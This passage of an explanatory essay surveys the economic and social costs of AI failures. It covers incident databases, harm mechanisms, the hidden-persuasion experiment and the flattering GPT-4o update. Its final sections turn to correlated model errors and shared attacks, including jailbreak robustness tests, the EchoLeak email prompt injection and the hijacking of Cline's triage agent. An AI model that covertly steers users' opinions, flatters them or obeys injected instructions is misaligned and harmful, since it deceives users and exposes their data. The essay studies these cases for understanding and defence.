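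Publicity depended more on who the victim was than on how much they lost. Lemkin got the data back, but the developer of the stock-options software did not, and that loss is known only through one Reddit post.

### Bard and the missing $100 billion

In February 2023, Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample reply that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, the largest figure in this literature. The headline of Olson (2023), *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, attributes the whole sum to the error, and Le Jeune and colleagues treat the incident as the more significant of their two cases of financial loss.

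An agency report carried by TechCentral (2023) also attributed Alphabet's 9% fall to a company event that failed to impress and fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft's shares rose 3% that day on its plans to build ChatGPT into its own products, according to The Conversation's *Google's search business doesn't have to be killed by AI chatbots*. Alphabet's shares had gained 15% since the start of the year, so they were still up about 5% after the fall.

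Economists usually try to isolate the effect of an event with an event study, which estimates an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the rest of the market

Suppose a company's shares fall 9% on a day when an index of its rivals rises 1%. If the shares normally move in step with the index, the abnormal return is −10%. But if the index rose only because investors moved their money from the company to a rival, the shares should be compared with an unchanged index, and the abnormal return is −9%. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle, warns of this problem, with the chip makers Intel and AMD as its example. Even a perfect index could not separate the effect of the wrong answer from that of the disappointing event, since investors learned of both at about the same time.

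The $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value was a paper loss for shareholders, not a payment by the company, so it can't be used to estimate what a wrong answer costs. The fall did coincide with a factual error in an advertisement, and a firm about to launch a chatbot might reasonably check its own advertisement for errors.

### Whether customers and investors forgive

Srinivasan and Abi ran eight experiments on how consumers judge a brand after an error has harmed someone. Consumers judged the brand less negatively when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had. They saw the algorithm as less able to intend and act, so they held it less responsible.

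This leniency shrank when the algorithm had human features such as a name, when it used machine learning, when its task was subjective, and when its task was interactive. Customer-service chatbots often meet all four conditions. A shop that gives its refund agent a first name may therefore be forgiven less for the agent's mistakes than it would be for a faulty online form.

Evidence from share prices is limited. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21% after AI incidents, but it covers only five American firms, so one firm with other problems could dominate the average. It also finds higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow at firms with incidents than at those without. The incidents may have caused this, or struggling firms may buy cheaper systems and check them less. Short-term share prices also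 don't show whether customers stay away a year later.

### The argument from market discipline

On one view, none of this requires outside intervention, because companies know their products better than regulators do, and a company that expects its chatbot's mistakes to reach the newspapers will test it, restrict it or not release it. Publicity sometimes does have this effect. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose safety records in their financial filings. It also cites a study in which AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. In the review of 68 conversations, nearly a third of the incidents led to a patch or a shutdown.

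The figures from the mines and the audit, however, were comparable and were published whether or not they made a good story, whereas newspapers choose errors that are funny or shocking. If a shop's refund agent swears at one customer, a screenshot can embarrass the company worldwide. A customer who is wrongly refused a $40 refund has only a dull complaint. A company guided by publicity would therefore fix the swearing first, even if the agent wrongly refused 50 such refunds a day and customers lost $730,000 a year.

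The Air Canada case allows a rough estimate of how much bad publicity would have to cost a company for its losses to equal its customers' losses. Suppose an error of that kind costs each customer C$650, and one such error in 10,000 becomes a news story. Each story would then have to cost the company C$6.5 million. A famous case might do that much damage to an airline, but there is no good measurement of this. Refunds and lost repeat business would also cost the company money, so the publicity would not have to account for the full amount.

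Some of the damage also falls on other companies. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use unrelated ones. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites earlier work in which people generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one person's failure to other people. A careless company would then bear only part of the damage from its failure, and some would fall on careful companies that could not have prevented it. Sometimes a rival gains customers instead, which gives companies a stronger reason to prevent failures.

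Investors could in principle make up for what customers don't notice, but they learn little about AI failures from the companies themselves. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents involving 21 American-listed companies and searched each company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from the 12 months after the incident. The companies identified only four of the incidents in these filings. Counting disclosures of related legal consequences raised the total to seven, mostly cases with large financial effects or formal legal action, such as Zillow's write-down.

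Companies have become more willing to describe the risks in general terms. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that appeared in neither the filing before the incident nor the one after, and this share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents over the full period.

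American law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so companies like Alphabet may have stayed silent about most AI incidents because the incidents cost them too little to matter. Allmendinger and colleagues could observe disclosures but not costs, so they can't rule out that some companies hid significant losses. If the losses were small, fear of bad publicity gives the largest companies only a weak reason to prevent most errors. A small online shop is less likely to attract a scandal but has less revenue to absorb one.

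*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dedicated item for AI incidents on Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between regular filings. This would give investors more information to act on, but only about companies that file with the SEC. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no such company. OpenAI, which was still private, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

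## Harm to individuals and society from products with no physical danger

A product can harm the people who use it, or people who have never heard of it, without the company losing data or its reputation. Companies seldom report such harm, so much of what researchers know about it comes from the news. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used reported incidents from the AI Incident Database to work out how AI systems hurt people. Le Jeune and colleagues also searched this database for chatbot failures. Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

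### Six mechanisms of harm

CSET researchers had already annotated more than 200 incidents, tracing how the use of a system led to harm. They counted an incident as AI harm only if the system's behaviour was directly linked to the harm. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from the patterns in these cases. But the researchers had not picked the incidents at random, and the database had grown by more than half since they began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore drew a random sample of 200 incidents and sorted them by mechanism to check that the six still applied.

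| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | Users turn an ordinary system to harmful ends | Trolls report a TikTok user's posts in large numbers so that the automatic filter removes them |
| Attack | Someone defeats the system's protections | Prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards |
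| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | A formula miscalculates disabled people's care hours |
| Failure of human oversight | The people checking the system accept its errors | Staff confirm false accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but has harmful side effects where it is used | Scheduling software gives workers unpredictable hours |

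AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 of the 200 incidents, though one incident can involve several mechanisms. In another 48, somebody had deliberately used AI to do harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether they had misused an ordinary model or used one built to do harm. Most incidents were unintentional, although Hoffmann counted borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent.

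Because the random sample contains only 200 incidents, the share of AI failures in the whole database is probably between 38% and 51%. The database also includes car crashes and military systems, so the sample isn't limited to ordinary products.

### An error, a failed review and a tool that worked

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give people with disabilities under Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The algorithm calculated the hours from a health questionnaire. Many people's hours fell sharply after the state introduced it, although their needs had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the software's supplier found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its results were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme.

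This software is a borderline case of an ordinary product, because a person who loses care can be physically harmed. The fault was mundane, and the agency could probably have exposed it with a cheap test, by running the algorithm on people whose needs had not changed and looking at everyone whose hours dropped. Hoffmann also recommends that organisations using AI let people appeal to a human reviewer, since many people can't afford to sue.

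The testing company ETS ran an English test that immigrants to Britain took for their visas. To catch people who had sent someone else to take it, ETS used software that searched for the same voice on several recordings. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. ETS declared a result invalid only if two staff members agreed, which they did for more than half of the flagged tests. They marked the rest as questionable and cleared none. The British government cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people.

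A warning that appears almost every time carries almost no information. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged candidate had used a stand-in was

P(stand-in | flag) = P(flag | stand-in) × P(stand-in) ÷ P(flag)

The first term on the right can't exceed 1, and P(flag) was 0.97. If one candidate in ten had used a stand-in, the chance that a flagged candidate had used one was therefore at most 0.1 ÷ 0.97, or 10.3%. The reviewers had barely more reason to suspect a flagged candidate than one picked at random.

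Hoffmann thinks two habits probably influenced the reviewers. People tend to regard a machine's output as more objective than it is and to stay close to the first answer they see. A second reviewer adds little protection if both reviewers have seen the same flag. A better voice check would have flagged fewer honest people, but reviewers who cleared nobody would still have confirmed its remaining mistakes.

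Some reviewers also have good reasons not to overrule an AI product. NarxCare, a tool for American doctors and pharmacists, gives each patient a score for the risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences therefore follow the score closely, and some patients in chronic pain struggle to get their medicine. A more accurate score would be wrong about fewer patients, but doctors would still be afraid to overrule it.

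Starbucks used scheduling software to match staff to the number of customers it expected. Even without malfunctioning, the software kept changing workers' shifts, often at short notice, and varied their weekly hours so much that they could not plan their finances or their lives outside work. A more robust forecast might have made this worse by letting the software follow changes in demand more closely. A rule against changing shifts with less than two weeks' notice would have helped, but only someone who had considered the workers' interests would have thought to add it.

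Search and recommendation tools can do this kind of harm too. An audit of Amazon found that, for popular vaccine terms, its search engine ranked products containing misinformation above products that corrected it. Amazon then recommended more of the misleading products to customers who had interacted with them. The algorithms were promoting popular and relevant items, as Amazon intended.

Making a model more robust can prevent errors like those in Arkansas. It helps little when reviewers accept whatever the software flags, and it does nothing for workers whose interests the software was never meant to serve. Monitoring helps somewhat more than a robust model alone. If ETS had counted the flags and assigned someone to check the count, it would have seen that something was wrong. That person would also have needed the authority to stop the process.

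Hoffmann's count of 89 AI failures is not a count of incidents that robustness work could have prevented. It includes biased results, which greater robustness may not change, and it excludes attacks, which robustness work also covers but Hoffmann counts separately. For a company deciding what to spend, how failures happen matters more than the total. An employer with a scheduling tool would probably learn more from talking to its staff than from another round of accuracy tests.

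### Simple software and powerful models

Hoffmann also concludes that a model's capability has so far been only weakly related to its risk of harm. The Arkansas algorithm and the voice check each did one narrow job, and rules that apply only above a certain level of computing power would not have covered either. In Hoffmann's view, how people design, test, use and govern a system is a better guide to its risk than how capable it is.

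The evidence for this consists of examples, not a calculated correlation. Outsiders often can't tell which model was involved in an incident, and nobody knows how often each kind of system was used without trouble. Simple algorithms have also had many more years to make decisions about people. The examples show that a product can do serious harm without an advanced model, but not whether a more capable model is more or less likely to do harm each time someone uses it. CSET's *Key Takeaways From “The Mechanisms of AI Harm”* accepts that the pattern may change as general-purpose models spread through business and government.

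### What gets into the database

Recorded incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), and the numbering in the AI Incident Database has since reached 1697. But as with deleted databases, a rising count does not necessarily mean a rising accident rate.

The count depends partly on what the editors look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there, then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

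The OECD monitor, which searches more widely by processing news articles automatically, listed about 18,900 incidents and hazards in November 2026, roughly eleven times the narrower search's total. In its data, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to attract more attention.

Journalists prefer striking stories, so Hoffmann suspects that the database contains too few cases of integration harm. A changed shift at a coffee shop does not make the news until thousands of workers have the same complaint. There may also be no single event to report if students learn less because they rely on AI, or if people neglect their friends for an AI companion. Hoffmann left such effects out of the study, so they need other kinds of evidence.

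### Whether people stop noticing errors

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that AI may gradually make people and institutions worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. Users come to trust an assistant that is usually right, so they check it less. Its errors look like ordinary work and pass into later decisions. Because serious failures are rare, users get few reminders to be careful. Eventually, the person who signs off an organisation's decisions may lack the time, evidence or authority to question any of them, a situation the paper calls "fictional human oversight".

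An invented example shows how this could cancel out an improvement in the model. An office assistant drafts 1,000 letters a week:

| | Letters with errors | Share that staff catch | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Newer model | 20 | 30% | 14 |

The newer model makes fewer than half as many errors, yet more of them reach customers because the staff have stopped reading carefully. If the staff still caught 60% of the errors, only eight would get through and the newer model would be an improvement. The argument therefore depends on how much less carefully the staff read, which will differ between offices.

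Good evidence supports parts of this account. The ETS reviewers cleared nobody, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Kasneci and Kasneci also cite studies in which people accepted wrong recommendations and explanations did not reliably make them more careful. The larger claim, that whole professions or societies are losing the ability to correct errors, is much less certain. Kasneci and Kasneci call their paper a perspective piece and say it does not estimate how common these problems are.

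Some of it could be measured with little effort. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting known errors and recording how many the reviewers find. An office could add ten faulty letters to each week's thousand and see whether reviewers catch fewer over the year. Counting approvals would not be enough, because staff may approve nearly everything either because the model is excellent or because they have stopped reading.

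### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Slow influence on people's opinions is easier to test, and the best experiment so far found much less of it than many people feared. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states. Participants spent four weeks getting to know the chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week.

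One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
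|---|---|---|
| Average movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support if the policy were on a ballot | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden argument could easily have had no effect on the ballot question. A more sensitive index of three questions showed a small shift, but the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that it grew over time.

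The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. It had few chances to argue even though Velez and colleagues had chosen a topic connected to everyday worries about work and money, and had added economic news and suggested questions partway through to create more openings.

The rarity of the hidden attempts doesn't fully explain their smaller effect. Even among people who received the chatbot's argument, the estimated shift was only about a fifth of that from the open conversation. Those whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument, and the typical hidden attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

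Participants in the hidden-argument group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably persuade more people, but would also be easier to catch.

Other experiments show how strong open persuasion can be. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters over 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and in one test were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity. This is consistent with the eight-week result, because participants in these studies have agreed to discuss a subject with someone who wants to change their minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews the research and finds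 no evidence of similar effects outside studies.

Some evidence also suggests that people can still correct a false belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models allowed to lie could raise or lower belief in the theory, but later corrections reversed the increase. Models instructed to give only accurate information were much less able to promote the theory.

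These results give less reason to expect that small, hidden nudges will add up to a large change in opinion. They are less directly relevant to Kasneci and Kasneci's argument. Researchers supplied the correction in the conspiracy study, whereas the worry about offices is that nobody will notice that a correction is needed. The eight-week experiment also did not examine whether people had become worse at checking the chatbot's answers.

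The experiment by Velez and colleagues was also limited to one fairly obscure policy, deliberately restrained instructions, and a model with no special training in persuasion. The researchers expect smaller effects on topics where people have firmer views, but they point out that a small shift could matter in a close election. If ten million voters used such a chatbot and one in 100 changed sides, those 100,000 people would be more than enough to decide some contests.

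### The model that flattered its users

The experimental chatbot struggled because people rarely raised its subject and it had to argue against their views. A chatbot that agrees with its users avoids both problems. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case because the company described its causes in detail. OpenAI wrote that the model had urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

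The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more replies that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

A simplified example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank reply to an angry user scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the frank reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5. Training then makes the model more flattering, although the methods for scoring quality and approval have not changed.

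The model flattered people in ordinary conversations, without strange inputs or an attacker, so tests of whether its behaviour stayed the same under small disturbances would not have revealed the problem. The flattery did break OpenAI's own rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its published model specification has a whole section against sycophancy. But the safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested how the model answered questions about suicide and health.

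How much harm the update did is unknown. OpenAI described the risk to mental health but didn't say how many people were affected. Atherton groups 11 of the entries added between May and July 2026 under chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks, and many of them rest on allegations. In one, GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, allegedly reinforced a man's delusions before a suicide attempt. The database dates that incident to 28 March 2025, four weeks before the flattering update, so withdrawing the update could not have prevented it.

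Robustness engineering in the broad sense still helped, because OpenAI was monitoring the release and had an earlier version to return to. Before the rollback, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the model's standing instructions. It later promised to test for flattery before each release, and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users seem to like the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

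## How one fault reaches many products

When OpenAI's 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter people, the change reached all its users because they shared one model. Many companies now build products on a handful of such models. A fault in one model could turn up in a shop's refund agent, a bank's help desk and a language tutor in the same week. Engineers call it correlated failure when several systems fail on the same input, or at the same time, because of a shared cause.

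### How a fault spreads

A fault spreads most directly through a shared base model, a general model that companies adapt for their own products. If the model confuses "within 30 days" with "after 30 days" in some language, every shop that uses it may give customers the wrong returns deadline. Models that companies build separately can still share training data. If a popular collection of payslips has none from a certain payroll system, several lenders' models may misread that system's payslips in the same way.

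In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. This is a cheap way to copy a strong model's skills, but it can copy weaknesses too. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Qwen and Llama, two models built by other companies. A buyer who chose one of each for variety could end up with two models trained on R1's outputs.

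A shared fault can also be in ordinary software. The hosting company Railway carried out deletions without a delay, which endangered other customers besides PocketOS. When Railway later added a delay, it protected all of them at once. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) describes the same benefit in machine learning generally, where one improvement to a shared model or dataset can help thousands of users.

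Finally, products can pass errors to one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a company where separate AI agents for personnel, computer access and payroll must coordinate on each new hire. If the personnel agent recorded a new clerk as a director, the other two could give the clerk a director's access and salary, though each worked correctly from what it received. Reid and colleagues conclude that individually safe agents may not be safe together. They identify ways such systems can fail, but don't estimate the resulting damage.

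### The same average with much worse weeks

Suppose n products each have a weekly loss with variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ (rho). The variance of the total loss is

nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 100 products each fail in 1% of weeks, there is an average of one failure a week, whatever the correlation between them. If the products fail independently, the standard deviation of the number of failures per week is about 1, and 92% of weeks have two failures or fewer. If they always fail together, the standard deviation is about 10, because all 100 fail in 1% of weeks and none fail in the rest. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 3.3.

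A customer who uses only one of the products may notice no difference, since it fails in one week out of 100 whether or not the others fail with it. But suppose a repair firm can handle five failures a week. It would get more than that about once in 36 years if the products fail independently, but about every two years if they fail together.

If harms simply add up, correlation between failures leaves the average yearly harm unchanged. It increases the harm when people depend on other products as a fallback. A customer whose bank's chatbot is down can phone the bank, but not if every bank's chatbot is down and everyone is calling. Correlation is therefore a stronger reason for robustness work on widely shared parts, or on products with no substitute, than on a recipe app.

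### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) is the largest early measurement. It used language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and examined cases where two models were both wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
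| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

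Shared errors limit what a product's maker can gain by taking a vote among several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. But in this test, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

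Many companies use a second model to check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a shop's refund agent accepts 10% of false claims and the model that checks it accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% do. At worst, the agent accepts every false claim that the checker accepts, so 5% get through, the same share as with the checker alone.

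Buying the checker from a different company may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with openly available weights on claims from five datasets, using simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a shop would learn more by testing its chosen pair on its own refund claims than by checking whether the models come from different companies.

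### Shared faults or hard questions?

Two students who have never met may both give the same wrong answer to a trick question. The random-guessing baseline used by Kim and colleagues ignores this because it treats every wrong answer as equally likely. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) therefore repeated the analysis in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* with a method from educational testing. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

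The method estimates the chance that a model gets an item right as

Φ(aθ + d)

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, d is higher for easier items, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each possible answer as a separate item, so the method could also allow for tempting wrong answers. Most of the correlation on the Helm leaderboard then disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face it shrank, but models still clustered by developer and family. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture there, in the sense that models resemble one another more than the questions can explain.

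Jo and colleagues don't conclude that Helm's models are independent. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models also looked uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models. If every model in a group misses a question because of a shared fault, the method cannot detect the fault and records the question as hard. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation.

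The same problem affects a study of forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 yes-or-no events, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. On that measure, two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither knew of the other. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

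The shop with a refund agent loses $40 when a false claim gets past both models, whatever the reason for the joint error, but the reason affects the remedy. If both models learned the same mistake from the same data, a differently trained model might catch it. If the claim is hard to judge from the customer's message alone, the shop needs other evidence, such as the courier's tracking record.

### When everyone buys the better ranking

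Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiters' ranking, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

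Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters but leaves the two firms worse off on average if both use it than if both keep their recruiters. Each firm still does better by using it, whatever the other firm does. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is still better on average than the second name on that list. The other is that a firm choosing second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

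An invented case, calculated with one of the ranking models in their paper, shows the effect. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm:

| | Best candidate ranked first | Average total value of the two hires |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own recruiters | 57% of the time | 2.48 |
| Both firms use the shared algorithm | 60% of the time | 2.47 |

The difference comes from the firm that chooses second. If it uses the shared algorithm, it takes the second name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. Its own recruiters would instead judge the two remaining candidates afresh and might notice a good one whom the first firm passed over.

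The loss is only half a percent in this example and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own. If the algorithm ranked the best candidate first 70% of the time, the shared list would be clearly better. The effect also disappears in some other models of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a similar hiring market and finds that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

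The theorem also depends on competition for the same candidates. It could apply to hiring tools, or to property companies that use the same software to bid for houses. It has little bearing on two shops whose chatbots answer questions about different parcels.

### People whom every system fails

An average can look fine while the same few people lose every time. Bommasani and colleagues call this outcome homogenization and measure it for individuals with a ratio:

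H = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three would wrongly reject the same 0.1% of applicants (10% × 10% × 10%). If all three actually wrongly reject 2%, H is 20 (2% ÷ 0.1%). An H of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. H can be very high even when few people are affected, because accurate systems would rarely all fail the same person by chance. A regulator would therefore need to know the percentage of applicants whom all three lenders wrongly reject, as well as H.

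Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared parts increase the overlap. On three fairness datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, which surprised them. The overlap was larger when they trained only a simple final layer on top of the shared model than when they adjusted the whole model. Two companies that start from the same model may therefore fail different people, depending on how they adapt it.

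Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on job applicants. They had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés, and assumed that each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for a similar job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the 20 firms used different language models, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure doesn't measure unfair rejections.

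Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is largely mistaken. Raghavan had co-written the 2021 theorem and the study of how to measure monoculture. Their main reply is that firms need to fill their jobs. If 90 firms each have one job and 100 people apply, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Once one firm hires its top candidate, the candidate it ranked second may become the next firm's first choice. A biased shared algorithm could put one group at the bottom of every list, but separate algorithms can also leave a whole group without jobs, and a regulator may detect bias more easily in one algorithm than in 90.

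Part of the simulation by Kim and colleagues supports them. When each firm could hire only one person, successful applicants got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the best-ranked people could choose among several offers. Firms hired the best people when they used the newest models. Those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but their accuracy more than made up for it.

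Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Separate algorithms can capture different information about a candidate, and a platform that stops showing someone after a few recruiters scroll past may never collect the data that would reveal its mistake. In their hiring simulations, an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than separate ones, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates did best. They concede that this may be impractical, since someone has to produce all the estimates.

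Hedden and Raghavan's reply about jobs doesn't apply to every product. A shop has no fixed number of refunds, so if a fraud check wrongly refuses one customer, nobody else gets the money. If every shop bought the same check, that customer could be refused everywhere, and the total number of wrongly refused customers could rise or fall with one supplier's mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion can get worse where places are not limited, and give film awards as an example. The objections they examine also don't include attacks, where sharing a weakness is most clearly a disadvantage.

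### One attack against many products

A test of a single model shows how easily an attacker can break it, but not whether the same attack would work on others. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure for a whole group of models, which they call systemic adversarial robustness:

fewest different attacks needed to break a chosen share of the models ÷ number of models

If one attack breaks all six models in a group, the score is 1/6. If each model needs its own attack, the score is 1. A low score means an attacker can reuse the same attack against many products.

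They then trained groups of language models on the outputs of a common teacher and counted the attacks needed to make every model in the group answer a harmful request. The figures are averages over 100 requests:

| Group | Before | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

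Some of this decline may be because each model became weaker, not because the models became more alike. In a separate group of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the score for breaking 85% of the group fell by 15%. The attacks also relied on access to the models' internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. But the search may have missed more efficient combinations of attacks, so the true numbers could be lower.

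For products connected to private data, prompt injection is the more immediate concern. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read a company's emails, chats and files. An outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak information from these sources, even if the employee clicked on nothing. The same approach might have worked against many organisations. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, and it protected them all with one repair on its own servers.

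EchoLeak, like most attacks that Hoffmann found in the AI Incident Database, was an experiment that caused no real-world harm. That record became less reassuring in February 2026, after an attack on the coding tool Cline. Cline's makers used an AI agent to sort bug reports, and the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a hostile report could let an attacker take over the agent and then reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. About a week later, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. Users downloaded that version about 4,000 times before Cline's makers withdrew it.

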